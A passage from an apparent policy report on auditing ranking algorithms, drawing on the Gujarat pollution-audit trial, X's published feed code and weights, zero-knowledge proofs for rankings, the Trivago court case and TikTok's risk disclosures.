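Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan did so with pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, and published the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). Gujarat required certain industrial plants to have a private auditor measure their air and water pollution each year and report to the state regulator. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, as platforms do under the DSA.

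The researchers worked with the regulator on a two-year trial covering 473 plants. About half the plants continued as before. For the others, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned auditors to plants at random.
- They paid the auditors a fixed fee from a central pool, set to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- They sent independent engineers to repeat a random sample of the auditors' measurements soon afterwards. These repeat visits are known as back-checks.
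- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to those from the back-checks.

The researchers also took back-check measurements at plants under the old system to test the auditors' accuracy. The auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine solid matter in smoke, but the true figure was 59%. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

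Across the pollutants, about 29% of readings under the old system falsely showed that a plant was complying. The reforms reduced this share to roughly 6%. Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more truthfully at the plants where the new rules applied, which suggests that the main problem was their incentives, not a lack of skill or equipment.

Plants with reformed audits also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread in the readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts. They had the most to lose from an honest report, because Gujarat's regulator reserved its heaviest penalties for extreme violations.

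The researchers introduced the changes together, so their main comparison does not show how much each contributed. For example, random assignment might achieve little without back-checks, because an auditor who no longer needs to please the plant could still save money by inventing the readings.

### Which parts would work for ranking systems

The Commission could copy the central pool fairly easily. It already charges very large services a yearly fee to pay for their supervision, and could collect the cost of audits the same way. Platforms would still pay for the audits but would no longer choose the auditor.

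Random assignment would be harder, because Gujarat had hundreds of plants and many auditors, while the DSA covers a few dozen services and a handful of firms carry out most of the audits. Some of these firms would have to decline because of other work for the same platform, so a random draw might have only two or three candidates. Random assignment would still stop a platform from replacing an auditor because of its opinion, but it would not change a habit that the auditors share. A draw among EY, Deloitte, KPMG and BDO would probably have left X without an opinion on systemic risk whichever firm was picked. The Commission would have to separately tell auditors what they must grade during an investigation.

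Back-checks and accuracy pay work only if two people can measure the same thing independently. An engineer can return to a chimney a few days later, repeat the reading and compare it with a legal limit. A second auditor could check some features of a feed in much the same way, such as whether the option without profiling stays on after a user selects it, or whether a published statement about the relative importance of likes and replies matches the live weights.

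Suppose an auditor recomputes the scores for 1,000 recorded feed requests and reports that X's feed follows its configured weights. The regulator could pick 50 of the requests at random and have another firm repeat the calculation from the same saved models and settings. If the two firms disagreed about the order of the posts in ten of them, at least one firm would have made a mistake, and the regulator could find out which. It could then pay the auditor according to its accuracy, as in Gujarat. The platform would have to save the models and settings for each request, because the feed could change before the second check.

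There is no equivalent for the question of whether X's recommender systems endanger elections. If FTI says that they do and BDO says that they do not, a third firm's opinion could not show that either was wrong. Paying auditors to agree with the third firm would reward them for guessing its view. They might also settle on whatever most firms usually say, and at present firms often give no answer.

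The same applies to whether a feed serves its stated purpose, although FTI's recommendation that X define that purpose and set measures for it would have been a start. A randomly assigned auditor paid from a central pool could have made the same recommendation, but X could still have refused it, because the yearly audit only requires the company to explain why. In Gujarat, by contrast, plants had reason to expect the regulator to act on an honest report.

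## What X's published code shows about its ranking

X rejected its auditor FTI's recommendation to define the purpose of its recommender systems, but it has published much of their code, though no law required it to. When the platform, then called Twitter, first released code on 31 March 2023, its owner Elon Musk wrote that anyone would be able to determine "with reasonable accuracy" what it would probably show users. X has published several versions since. They differ most in whether they include the ranking weights.

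| Release | What it contained | What it left out |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Code for much of the feed, with the weights in a separate file of notes | Trained models, user data |
| September 2025 | An update to the same code, including new links to X's language model Grok | Weights, trained models, the instructions given to Grok |
| January 2026 | A new repository, rewritten around a ranking model derived from Grok | Weights, trained models, advertising code |
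| May 2026 | A small trained model, code for placing advertisements | Weights, the full-size model |
| August 2026 | Weights, more of the filters | The Grok systems that predict whether a post breaks X's rules |

### The weights of 2023

According to NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics' *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, it was Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, who found the 2023 weights. They were in a readme, a file of notes that accompanied the code for the ranking model. *Engagement Weight Calculator*, a web page that reproduces them, lists 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the post's author engages with. A reply was therefore worth 27 likes. (The NYU page has 27 retweets, but at these weights it would be 13.5.)

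In the earlier example of two posts, post A had a 0.10 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a reply, while post B had chances of 0.04 and 0.02. With a like worth 1 and a reply worth 27, the scores are

$$A = 0.10 + 27 \times 0.01 = 0.37 \qquad B = 0.04 + 27 \times 0.02 = 0.58$$

Post B scores much higher than post A, and 93% of its score comes from the predicted chance of a reply. To outrank B without a higher chance of a reply, A would need a chance of a like above 0.31, three times what it has. At these weights, the feed came close to ranking posts by how likely the viewer was to reply, and a reader could work this out from the notes without seeing any feeds.

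However, the same reader would have needed the rest of the code to predict the order. Bekavac and Mayer found that the March 2023 version multiplied the scores of posts from authors with a blue checkmark, which anyone could buy, by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for everyone else. If A's author had paid and B's had not, a viewer who followed neither would have seen A first, because A would have scored 0.74 and B 0.58. An outsider watching the feed might have concluded that Twitter gave replies less weight than it did.

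By 2025 X had removed these multipliers from the code that assembles the feed. It still passes the author's blue status to the ranking model, which may have learned to predict more or fewer likes for such authors. The code can't show which, because the effect would be inside the trained model, which X did not release.

The published weights also went out of date quickly. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* noted soon after the release that Twitter had already updated the file once, and that platforms change such weights often. Musk had said that the algorithm would change every 24 to 48 hours and that substantial improvements would appear in the public code. Bekavac and Mayer count two substantive updates to that repository, in July 2023 and September 2025.

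### Tracing the 2025 feed backwards

The 2025 version runs to about 615,000 lines, too many to read in full. Bekavac and Mayer, whose audit appeared in November 2026, therefore worked backwards from the finished feed. They first used X's help pages and staff posts to list the parts that X described as live or new. They then found the code that assembles the timeline, followed its connections to each of those parts, and traced every piece of information a part uses to its source. Some sources were in the repository. When the code instead called a service or read a setting that X had not published, they recorded a dead end.

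At each step they checked whether anything in the 2025 feed still called the code they were reading. X had left in place three abandoned pipelines from 2023, whose files refer to 36 settings that no longer exist anywhere in the release, including filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and links. A journalist who searched the repository for "competitor" could easily have reported that X was suppressing its competitors, based on code that the published feed never runs. The same files contain the names of the 17 weights from the 2023 ranker, which could also have misled someone looking for the current weights.

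Bekavac and Mayer acknowledge that their check covers only the connections in the published code, and that X may connect the parts differently on its own servers.

They sorted their findings into four classes by how much a reader can learn about each part. The 13 dead ends they recorded fall into three of these classes.

| Class | What the reader can see | Dead ends |
|---|---|---|
| I. Fully inspectable | The logic and the values it uses | None |
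| II. Parameter-dependent | The logic, but not the live values | The 30 ranking weights; the switches that turn Grok labels and other parts on or off; the settings behind X's reputation score for accounts |
| III. Interface only | That the code asks another system for an answer, and what kind of answer it receives | The main ranking model; an alternative ranking model; the service that scores how well a post fits a user's interests; the process that produces Grok's labels; the codes for Grok's topics; the index of "evergreen" videos |
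| IV. Opaque | A name | The definitions of Grok's labels; the list of "evergreen" posts; the source of the gold, grey and legacy checkmarks; the product behind the feed's video carousel |

The rule that drops posts more than 48 hours old belongs to class I because the limit is written into the code. The main ranking model, which X calls Navi, belongs to class III. The code sends it information about a post and receives fifteen probabilities, and nobody outside X can see how the model computes them.

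The published code shows that Grok labels some posts as spam and that a filter, if X has switched it on, removes them. But the release doesn't define spam, so a reader can't tell which posts the filter removes. An unusually strict definition would make the filter a means of promoting some speakers over others, without any change to the published code.

Bekavac and Mayer also found a Grok label for a post's political inclination, with values that include left, right and neutral. According to a programmer's comment beside it, X uses the label only for metrics, and it does not affect recommendations. The rest of the release is consistent with the comment, because no filter, score adjustment or model input uses the label. If a logging switch is on, X records how many left, right and neutral posts it showed to each user, and services outside the release could read those records. The audit therefore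 leaves open what else X does with the counts.

### Thirty weights set to zero

The 2025 code sets all 30 ranking weights to 0.0 by default, and X supplies the real values while the system is running. With the defaults, every post on the platform, including A and B, would score zero, so X must replace at least some of the zeros. The code names the actions that X predicts, but it doesn't show which weights X changes or which actions it rewards.

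An auditor with this code still does not know *w*. If the feed puts A first, a reply is worth less than six likes, and if it puts B first, a reply is worth more than six. This conclusion assumes that a like counts in a post's favour, which the code does not establish. Twenty-two of the weights can take any value from −10,000 to 10,000, so X could switch from rewarding most actions to penalising them without editing the published code.

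The weights are missing from X's published code, but their permitted ranges give a little evidence about the configured objective. The weight on reports can't be positive, and the five weights on dwell time, which is how long a user spends looking at a post, can't be negative. X could set any of these to zero, but without changing the code it could not use them to reward a post for being reported or punish it for holding someone's attention.

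The code also includes an option, off by default, that multiplies the weights by random factors, which are redrawn every day for each user. If X turned it on, an outsider who estimated *w* by combining observations from a thousand users would be averaging over a thousand slightly different sets of weights.

The default reduction for replies from accounts the viewer does not follow may also differ from the one X uses. The code multiplies the score by 0.75 because the viewer does not follow the author, and by another 0.75 because the post is a reply, which leaves 56.25% of the score. A real feed could use these values, unlike the zeros, but X can override them in the same way. If it had set both to 0.9, the reply would keep 81% of its score, and if it had set both to 1, there would be no reduction.

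Bekavac and Mayer suggest treating the 13 dead ends as a list of requests. Under Article 40 of the DSA, approved researchers can ask a very large platform for data that is not public, and a request for "the live values of these 30 settings on this date" is much easier to judge than a request for "your algorithm". Article 40 neither names nor excludes source code and settings, so it is unsettled whether it covers them.

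### The new repository

In January 2026 X published a rewritten system in a separate repository, xai-org/x-algorithm. Bekavac and Mayer did not analyse it, because they had already begun their study and X's own help pages still referred to the old system. Their findings concern the 2025 code, which X may have stopped using before their paper appeared.

The new system ranks posts with Phoenix, a model adapted from Grok. X writes in its documentation that it has "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics", but people at X still decide what the feed favours. Phoenix only predicts how likely a user is to take each action, such as a 2% chance of replying, and the final score is a weighted sum of these predictions. The model can learn the probabilities from data, but someone at X has to choose how much weight each action gets.

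The January version omitted those decisions. PPC Land also found no trained model or advertising code in it, although Musk had promised to release all the code used to recommend "organic and advertising posts". In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, the researcher Thickstun said of conclusions that others had drawn about the feed, "They can't possibly draw those conclusions from what was released."

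*Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, argues that Musk would not need to tell his programmers to favour populist politicians. Phoenix learns which posts attract reactions, and angry posts attract a lot of them, so the model would favour those politicians anyway. This argument would hold even for a complete release. The comment does not test it on X's data, but Facebook discovered the same mechanism in its own feed in 2019. Someone checking the code for political bias could miss this effect because the formula contains no reference to politics.

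In the May version, X (2026) added a small trained version of Phoenix, about 3 gigabytes in size, and a program that uses it to run the whole process of finding and ranking posts. X calls this model "mini" in its documentation, which includes the scoring formula but not the values of the weights. An outsider could now compute the chances of a like and a reply for post A, but the model X actually uses might give different chances, and without the weights the outsider could not combine them into X's score.

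Musk had also promised in January to repeat the release every four weeks, with notes explaining the changes. On that schedule, X would have made four more releases by mid-May and seven by 13 August. A copy of the repository with the May documentation shows only three sets of changes in total. In August, Business Standard's *X opens algorithm to public that determines how posts are ranked, filtered* reported only that X planned further updates "over time".

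### What the August weights reveal

X finally published the weights on 13 August 2026, according to Antipov (2026) in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* relays a TechCrunch report that the code was 10 to 15 times its previous size.

The most detailed reading is a blog post, *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose author went through the repository with the help of AI. It lists weights of 0.5 for a like, 5 for a reply, 20 for copying a post's link and −234 for a report. A separate reading by Business Insider, as summarised by Social Media Today, has the same 40-to-1 ratio between copying a link and a like, and gives about 5 for replies, quotes and shares by direct message. The finer details below come from the blog post alone.

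A reply was now worth 10 likes instead of 27. In units of one like, A scores 0.10 + 0.10 = 0.20, and B scores 0.04 + 0.20 = 0.24. B still leads, but by 0.04 instead of 0.21, so the correction factors can now reverse the order. For example, X multiplies the score of a post by 0.75 if the viewer does not follow its author. If the viewer follows A's author but not B's, B's score drops to 0.18 and A comes first.

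The reply weight also varies between posts. When two people follow each other, X adds 15 to the weight on replies to their original posts, which makes a reply worth 40 likes. If A's author and the viewer follow each other, A scores 0.10 + 0.40 = 0.50 and beats B by a wide margin. An outsider who saw A on top and applied the plain formula would conclude that X values a reply at less than six likes, but the true figures are 40 for A and 10 for B. The published file shows this difference, which an outsider who saw only the order of the posts would tend to miss.

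Public weights are easy to misread. Each of X's weights multiplies the predicted probability that one viewer will take an action, such as liking or reporting a post. If a viewer has a 5% chance of liking a post and a 1 in 10,000 chance of reporting it, the chance of a like raises the score by 0.025 (0.5 × 0.05) and the chance of a report lowers it by 0.0234 (234 × 0.0001), so they almost cancel out. Soon after the release, people divided 234 by 0.5 and announced that one report cancels 468 likes, but the weights do not apply to counts of other people's likes and reports.

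For the same reason, the action with the largest weight may not be the one the feed mainly rewards. According to code comments described in the blog post, the weights also account for how common each action is, so rare actions get larger weights. If viewers copy the link of a typical post once in a thousand views and like it once in twenty, copying contributes 0.02 to the score and liking contributes 0.025. An auditor would need the live predictions as well as the weights to find out which action decides the order of real feeds.

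X then adjusts the scores for reasons that have little to do with the user's predicted actions. It lowers the scores of further posts by the same author, with the second keeping 62.5% of its score and the fourth about 34%. It can lift one post by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers to around fifteenth place. It also reorders the top posts to reduce repetition. "X maximises predicted engagement" is a fair summary of the formula, but these adjustments are also part of the configured objective, and they give up some predicted engagement on the current page for variety and for a chance to learn about new posts.

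404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) describes an outside study in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* that found X's feed put engagement above everything else. That finding agrees with the published formula, in which every term of the main sum represents an action the user might take.

The weights are less consistent with X's reply to BDO's audit in 2025, in which X mentioned a lack of relative importance among the feed's parameters. X may have used different weights then, but BDO could have checked by asking for this file.

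### Whether X runs the code it publishes

The August file is still a self-report. X could publish one set of weights and run another, and the repository would look the same. Slashdot readers raised this within days, and one argued that publishing code adds no transparency when nobody can prove that the website uses it.

X let outside researchers try the new code first. According to ETV Bharat's *X Open-Sources Recommendation Algorithm On GitHub And Launches In-App Shadowban Checker* (2026), they trained and ran the Phoenix scoring system independently. This is good evidence that the code is complete enough to work, which was not true in January, but it provides no evidence that X's servers run the code, because the researchers trained their own model.

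X also began testing a page called Under the Hood, where selected users can download a list of labels X has attached to their accounts and posts. A user can look up a label's effect in the code and then check whether it seems to be hurting their posts. If X kept a label off the list, though, the user could not tell.

Some predictions based on the published code can be tested. Engadget reported that the January version filters out posts more than a day old. If ordinary posts from last week kept appearing in the ranked part of people's feeds, X would have to be using something other than that code to select them. But X could reply that it had changed the limit since the last release, and because it publishes irregularly, nobody outside the company could contradict it. A dated record of each change to the live settings would let outsiders check that claim.

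A regulator could check whether X runs the code it published by demanding the live code and settings and comparing their hashes with those of the published files, as gambling regulators do with casino software. The European Commission could request them in its investigation of X, which it expanded in 2026 to cover the Grok-based recommender. It had already extended to the end of 2026 an order requiring X to preserve material relating to its algorithms, as *Elon Musk's X to open source new algorithm in seven days* reported in January. The comparison needs the version that was live on a particular day, which X might have deleted without the order.

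The public would then have to trust the regulator's word, and the check would cover only the moments at which the regulator looked.

### Proving a ranking without revealing the model

Soon after the 2023 code release, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed that Twitter, now X, use zero-knowledge proofs so that users could check the ranking for themselves. These proofs allow someone to show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private numbers in it. Kang and colleagues have built software that produces them for machine-learning models, and Twitter's ranking model was one of their test cases.

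X would first publish a commitment, a short code computed from its model, its weights and a secret random number. Like a hash, the commitment would no longer match if X changed any of these, and the random number would stop anyone from finding the weights by testing guesses. Whenever X ranked a feed, it would also produce a proof of a statement such as "a model and weights that match this commitment give these posts this order". The user's phone could check the proof without seeing the model.

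To make the proof, X's software writes the calculation as a long list of equations, one for each small step. It then encodes the intermediate results as polynomials, so that a single false step would make the equations fail at almost every point. The checker tests a few random points, so a company that had cheated would be extremely unlikely to pass. Added randomness keeps the answers from revealing the underlying numbers.

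Suppose X commits to a secret *w* and shows B above A. For simplicity, suppose also that the user knows the four probabilities. The proof establishes that 0.04 + 0.02*w* is greater than 0.10 + 0.01*w* for the committed *w*, so the user learns that a reply is worth more than six likes, as in the original example. The user also learns that X applied the same *w* here as in every other feed proved under that commitment, which the order alone could not show. X therefore could not secretly use one set of weights for journalists and another for everyone else.

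The main obstacle is that producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model, often thousands of times as much, although checking it is quick. Researchers have since managed proofs for much larger language models, which is encouraging because Phoenix is built like one, but nobody could prove the scores in every feed that X serves. If proving one post's score took ten seconds of machine time, a feed with 1,700 candidates would need 4.7 hours. X could prove the scores of only the 35 or so posts it displayed in about six minutes, but then the user would not know whether a higher-scoring post had been left out.

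Random checks would greatly reduce the computing needed. X would have to commit to a record of each feed as it served it, before knowing which feeds a regulator would pick. The regulator could later choose 500 of them at random for X to prove. If X had departed from the committed system in 1% of feeds, the sample would have a more than 99% chance of including at least one of them. At 4.7 hours per feed, the 500 proofs would take about 2,400 hours of machine time, a small expense for a company of X's size.

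A proof of this kind would answer the readers on Slashdot, but if X kept the weights secret, the public would learn only that X had followed some fixed objective, not which one. X could also prove a fact about the committed weights, for example that a reply never counts more than ten times as much as a like. Someone would first have to decide which facts were worth proving, and a reasonable choice could easily miss something, as the mutual-follow bonus shows.

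A proof also takes the inputs as given. It could show that X removed a post because Grok had labelled it spam, but not that the post was spam. Running Grok again wouldn't settle this, because a language model may give a different answer the second time, as Bekavac and Mayer point out. A proof about ranking also wouldn't cover posts that never reached the ranker. The 2025 code contains extra routes, switched off by default, that can bring "evergreen" posts to users who would not otherwise get them, and X has not published how it chooses those posts. If X left an account out of that selection, there would be no score for a proof to verify.

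A proof that X computed its rankings correctly also doesn't show why X chose the weights. At some point X decided that a reply to a mutual follower should count for 40 likes instead of 10, presumably after testing the change against some measure of success. That measure is not part of the calculation that ranks a feed, so X could have proved its rankings correct both before and after the change without revealing that measure.

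## How an Australian court established what Trivago's hotel ranking favoured

In August 2018 the consumer regulator, the Australian Competition and Consumer Commission (ACCC), sued Trivago, a website that compares hotel prices. Much of the case depended on what Trivago's ranking favoured. Experts for both sides worked with a description of the algorithm, its weights, and records of real offers and rankings, material that platforms rarely give outsiders.

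### What Trivago told travellers

In its Australian television advertisements, Trivago promised "your ideal hotel for the best price", and in some it added that the site showed all the prices "for the exact same room". Australian networks aired such advertisements more than 15,000 times between August 2016 and May 2017.

A traveller who searched for a city on Trivago saw a list of hotels. For each hotel, Trivago showed several offers from booking sites such as Expedia, with one in large green type above a green "View Deal" button. In *Australian Competition and Consumer Commission v Trivago N.V* (2020), Justice Moshinsky of the Federal Court of Australia held that "best price" in Trivago's advertisements meant the cheapest price, because the advertisements described identical rooms.

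The judge also treated the layout as a claim. He found that a reasonable traveller would take the green offer (the "top offer" from here on) to be the cheapest for that hotel, or better than the others in some other way. A Trivago employee had written in an email that changing font sizes and colours significantly affected what users did. Between December 2016 and early January 2018, users clicked a top offer in about 20 million sessions and an offer in the longer "More Deals" list in only 1.4 million.

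The ACCC did not complain about the order of the hotels, which a separate algorithm determined. The court's findings therefore concern only the choice among offers for the same hotel.

### How Trivago scored an offer

Booking sites paid Trivago a fee each time someone clicked on one of their offers, whether or not that person booked. These fees were Trivago's main source of revenue. Each site bid the amount it was willing to pay, subject to a minimum that Trivago set.

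The algorithm gave every offer a composite score, and the highest-scoring offer became the top offer. The main inputs were the room price, the fee, and a "priority modifier" by which Trivago multiplied the fee. Others included the hotel's past click rate and the highest and lowest prices among the competing offers. The algorithm also estimated Trivago's revenue from showing an offer, called "gain", by multiplying the modified fee by the predicted chance of a click. It excluded any offer whose fee or gain was too low.

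The judgment does not give the full formula, because the experts discussed the commercially sensitive parts in closed court. An invented example shows how a fee can put a more expensive offer on top. Suppose an offer's score is 300, minus its price in dollars, plus ten times its fee in dollars.

| Invented offer | Price | Fee per click | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $200 | $1.00 | 110 |
| B | $210 | $2.50 | 115 |
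| C | $180 | $0.10 | 121 |

A scores 10 points more than B on price but 15 fewer on the fee, so B becomes the top offer. The traveller sees a price $10 higher than necessary, and Trivago earns $2.50 from a click instead of $1.

Offer C is the cheapest and would beat both, but if the minimum fee is 25 cents, Trivago excludes it. An auditor who checked only the scoring formula would miss this. Justice Moshinsky held that the minimum fee was enough by itself to make the advertisements misleading, because in at least some cases it kept the cheapest offer off the site.

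### How often a dearer offer came first

The experts examined Trivago's data for four capital cities on 9 December 2017, 3 January 2018 and 5 April 2018. They agreed that the top offer was not the cheapest in 66.8% of listings, where a listing means all the offers for one hotel on the traveller's dates.

Most of the differences were small:

| Top offer compared with the cheapest | Share of listings |
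|---|---|
| Same price | 33.2% |
| Up to 1% dearer | 29.9% |
| 1% to 5% dearer | 16.2% |
| 5% to 10% dearer | 9.4% |
| More than 10% dearer | 11.3% |

The 66.8% figure is strong evidence against a promise of the cheapest price, but a poor guide to how much travellers lost, because on a $200 room nearly half of the more expensive top offers would have cost at most $2 extra. The data also included offers that Trivago had filtered out. If the experts had compared the top offer only with offers a traveller could see, the figure would have been the same or lower.

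All three dates fell before the end of April 2018, but the judge found that Trivago's top offers misled travellers until the trial ended in September 2019. Trivago's expert searched the site in July and August 2019 and found 85 listings in which the top offer was at least 1% more expensive than the cheapest one displayed. So the practice had not stopped, although his searches do not show whether it was as common as before.

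### Two experts and one formula

The ACCC's expert was Victor Bajanov of the analytics firm Quantium, and Trivago's was David Parkes, a computer scientist at Harvard. Bajanov did not at first have all the weights, so he inferred them from the data. Parkes used the weights Trivago supplied. With either set of weights, price affected an offer's score more than any other input did on the first two dates. The result therefore did not depend entirely on Trivago's account of its weights, though both men relied on Trivago's data.

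Bajanov and Parkes disagreed about what determined the top offer. Bajanov trained a machine-learning model to predict the top offer from the inputs to Trivago's algorithm, then measured how much each input contributed to the model's predictions. Parkes varied the inputs and used the algorithm itself to see how the top offer changed. The table gives the range of their results over the three dates.

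| Input | Relative importance, Bajanov | Relative importance, Parkes |
|---|---|---|
| Price of the room | 0.7–1.0% | 45.5–60.0% |
| Fee per click | 52.9–59.2% | 33.8–44.8% |
| Priority modifier | 8.7–18.3% | 4.0–13.3% |

Price could explain most of the variation in scores without explaining which of the leading offers came first. Bajanov compared this to a 100-metre race, where age might explain much of the variation in running times across a large group but be little help in predicting which of the fastest few will win.

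Parkes answered by comparing hotels to the apartments in his neighbourhood, which all cost about the same because nobody visits an overpriced one. A model of which apartments people choose would give weight to natural light but not to price, even though price matters so much that landlords can't depart from the usual level. In his view, Trivago's ranking forced booking sites to compete on price, and the fee then acted as a tiebreaker.

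Bajanov and Parkes could both be right about the same formula. In the invented formula above, suppose all the prices for a hotel are within $1 of each other and fees range from $1 to $3. Any lead of more than 10 cents in the fee would outweigh the difference in price, so Bajanov's method would attribute almost every win to the fee. But if one booking site raised its price by $30, it would lose 30 points, and the largest advantage in fees would win back only 20. Parkes's method would therefore show that price was important.

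The experts accepted that each method was valid for its own question, and Justice Moshinsky did not choose between the methods. He noted that even on Parkes's figures the fee was the second most important input, which made it "a very significant factor". He also doubted that "tiebreaker" was the right word when the top offer was much more expensive than the cheapest.

The experts did agree about the listings that mattered most to the case. When a more expensive offer beat the cheapest one, the most common explanation was a difference in fees, and 95.9% of these winners had the higher fee. Parkes said in evidence that seeing this did not take elaborate analysis, because price and the fee were the inputs that mattered, so a more expensive offer would generally need a higher fee to win.

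Each side had picked its own expert, as platforms pick their auditors under the DSA. The judge found both men impartial, though he said Parkes should have described in his reports how much help he had from a consulting firm. The court also had a safeguard that a yearly DSA audit lacks, since each expert could examine the other's work on the same data, and the two had to write a joint report setting out where they agreed and which of Parkes's calculations Bajanov had not verified.

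### The defence that a high fee signals a good offer

Trivago admitted that its "best price" advertisements had misled some people, and that the top offer was not always the cheapest. It argued that a more expensive top offer was better in other ways, and that the fee booking sites paid per click helped to identify such offers. A booking site will pay more for a click if it expects the visitor to book, and visitors are more likely to book an attractive offer. Trivago could therefore treat a high bid as evidence of quality that its algorithm could not observe directly.

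Parkes supported this argument with the 85 listings from 2019. He checked whether the top offer and the cheapest one differed in free cancellation, bed size, free Wi-Fi, free breakfast and the option to pay at the hotel. They differed in some way 87% of the time, and where the differences were statistically significant, they favoured the top offer. Bajanov accepted the statistics but not the explanation, since neither he nor Parkes could see how booking sites decided what to bid.

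The judge agreed with Bajanov. Trivago's other expert, the economist Patrick Smith, had said that a bid might also depend on the booking site's profit margin, or on its hope that the customer would return directly next time. A site with a large margin could outbid a rival selling a better room. Smith had not tested his theory on data.

Parkes had not put a value on the extra features either, so his results could not show whether a free breakfast was worth the higher price. They also left out the offers Trivago had excluded for low fees. His results are some evidence that more expensive top offers tended to include more, but Trivago's layout implied that each top offer was the best one for its hotel. The appeal judges later noted that many of the top offers in his sample were worse than the cheaper offer in at least one respect.

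Trivago also pointed to the priority modifier, which it said reflected the quality of the page a traveller reached after clicking. But neither expert had been able to examine how Trivago calculated that quality score, and Trivago called none of its staff to explain it. The judge refused to take the company's description on trust. He added that a well-designed booking page would not improve the room itself.

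Trivago's explanations on its site also did not help its case. From October 2017, travellers who moved the mouse over a small button could read that the ranking took account of several factors, including "the level of compensation provided by the booking sites". A fuller page in 2018 mentioned the fee after the traveller's search criteria, the price and the offer's general attractiveness. The judge found that this page played down the fee. The page also did not mention that Trivago excluded offers with low fees. A list of main parameters under the DSA can likewise play down a factor or omit an exclusion rule.

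### The appeal and what the court had found

Trivago appealed, arguing that the ACCC had promised to prove that Trivago chose top offers "primarily" by fee, when price counted for more in the score. In *Trivago N.V. v Australian Competition and Consumer Commission* (2020), three judges of the Federal Court of Australia rejected this argument. The ACCC had also alleged, and proved, that the algorithm gave significant weight to the fee. The top offer was often not the cheapest and had nothing else that made it the best, which was enough to show that travellers had been misled.

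After the first ruling, the ACCC's chair, Rod Sims, had gone further, saying in the ACCC's *trivago misled consumers about hotel room rates* that Trivago had ranked room rates "primarily" by how much the booking sites would pay it. That fairly describes the cases in which a more expensive offer beat the cheapest, but the court did not find it true of the ranking as a whole. In the invented formula, a booking site that charged $300 for the $200 room would need to pay about $11 a click to beat offer A, so it could not simply buy the top position regardless of its room rate.

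In April 2022 the Federal Court of Australia ordered Trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties, as well as the ACCC's costs (ACCC, *trivago to pay $44.7 million in penalties for misleading consumers*). The case had also covered a practice unrelated to the scoring. Trivago displayed a higher price in red beside the top offer, as if for comparison, although the higher price was sometimes for a better category of room.

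### Why the ACCC could prove its case

Trivago had made a specific claim about something measurable. Once the judge had decided that "best price" meant the cheapest, the experts could test the claim by checking each listing for an offer cheaper than the top one. Nobody can test Meta's claim about value to Instagram users this way.

The ACCC could also use its legal power to demand information that Trivago had not published, and the figures on clicks came from Trivago's answer to one such demand. During the case, the experts received the data and descriptions they needed to study the scoring. A researcher who collected prices from the website could have found top offers that were not the cheapest, but would not have seen the fees or the excluded offers, and might well have accepted Trivago's explanation that the more expensive offers were better.

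The second part of the claim, that a more expensive top offer was better in some other way, was almost as vague as Meta's. The judge could reject it without defining a good hotel offer, because both experts agreed that the algorithm used no information about the room except its price. The same argument would be much harder to make against a feed. Likes, replies and survey answers are plausibly some evidence of what a user values, so an auditor who found them in the formula could not rule out that the feed was pursuing its stated objective.

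Under Australian consumer law, the ACCC had to show that travellers were likely to be misled, not that Trivago intended to mislead them, so the court did not have to decide why Trivago gave the fee so much weight. As a result, the judgments establish much about what the ranking was configured to favour, but they do not identify the metric Trivago used to decide which ranking changes to launch.

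## TikTok's feed: the company's account, its internal documents and the Commission's findings

Some evidence of how TikTok judges changes to its app and its For You feed became public by accident. The feed is a continuous stream of short videos chosen for each user. Outsiders can compare this evidence with TikTok's own explanations and with the preliminary findings of a regulator that tested the feed.

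### TikTok's published account

In a public post in June 2020, TikTok described its mission as inspiring creativity and bringing joy. It listed three groups of signals behind the feed: what a user does, such as liking a video or watching it to the end; details of the video, such as its sounds and hashtags; and settings such as language and country. TikTok later gave essentially the same three categories as its main parameters under the DSA.

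The post also stated that watching a longer video to the end counts for more than being in the same country as its creator, as most people would have guessed. A comparison between watching a video and tapping "not interested" would have been more useful, because the Commission's case came to depend on that comparison.

TikTok has since published more about repetitive recommendations in its 2025 risk assessment under the DSA, which Isola (2026) examines in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* The company accepts that recommendations based on past behaviour can narrow what a person sees, and that repeated viewing of similar videos can harm well-being even if every video follows the rules. Its main safeguard is "dispersion", a set of models meant to avoid runs of similar videos on themes that may become harmful through repetition. A company has little reason to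 invent a risk in its own product, so these admissions are fairly good evidence that the risk is real.

The evidence that dispersion works is much weaker. TikTok does not state how much repetition it allows. It rates the broad category of "Online Engagement Risks", which also includes dangerous challenges, as a whole, putting the risk at medium-high before its safeguards and medium after them. TikTok bases the lower rating partly on the number of videos it removed for breaking its rules on self-harm and dangerous challenges. But dispersion deals with videos that break no rule, as Isola points out. TikTok could remove twice as many videos without changing whether someone sees a fifth sad video in a row. TikTok also reports how many people use the tools it gives them, but not what effect those tools have.

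### The Kentucky documents

In October 2024, Kentucky and more than a dozen other US states sued TikTok over harm to young users. Kentucky's complaint quoted internal TikTok documents in passages its lawyers had blacked out. Kentucky Public Radio found that anyone could read the hidden text by pasting it into another file. The station and NPR reported the contents, and a judge then sealed the complaint.

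Some of the excerpts concern a tool that prompts teenagers to stop after a set time each day, 60 minutes by default. NPR reported that in TikTok's tests the tool reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 to 107 minutes a day, a fall of 1.4%. TikTok had planned to judge the tool by whether it improved public trust through media coverage. A project manager wrote that the goal was not to reduce time spent, and another employee described the goal as helping with daily active users and retention.

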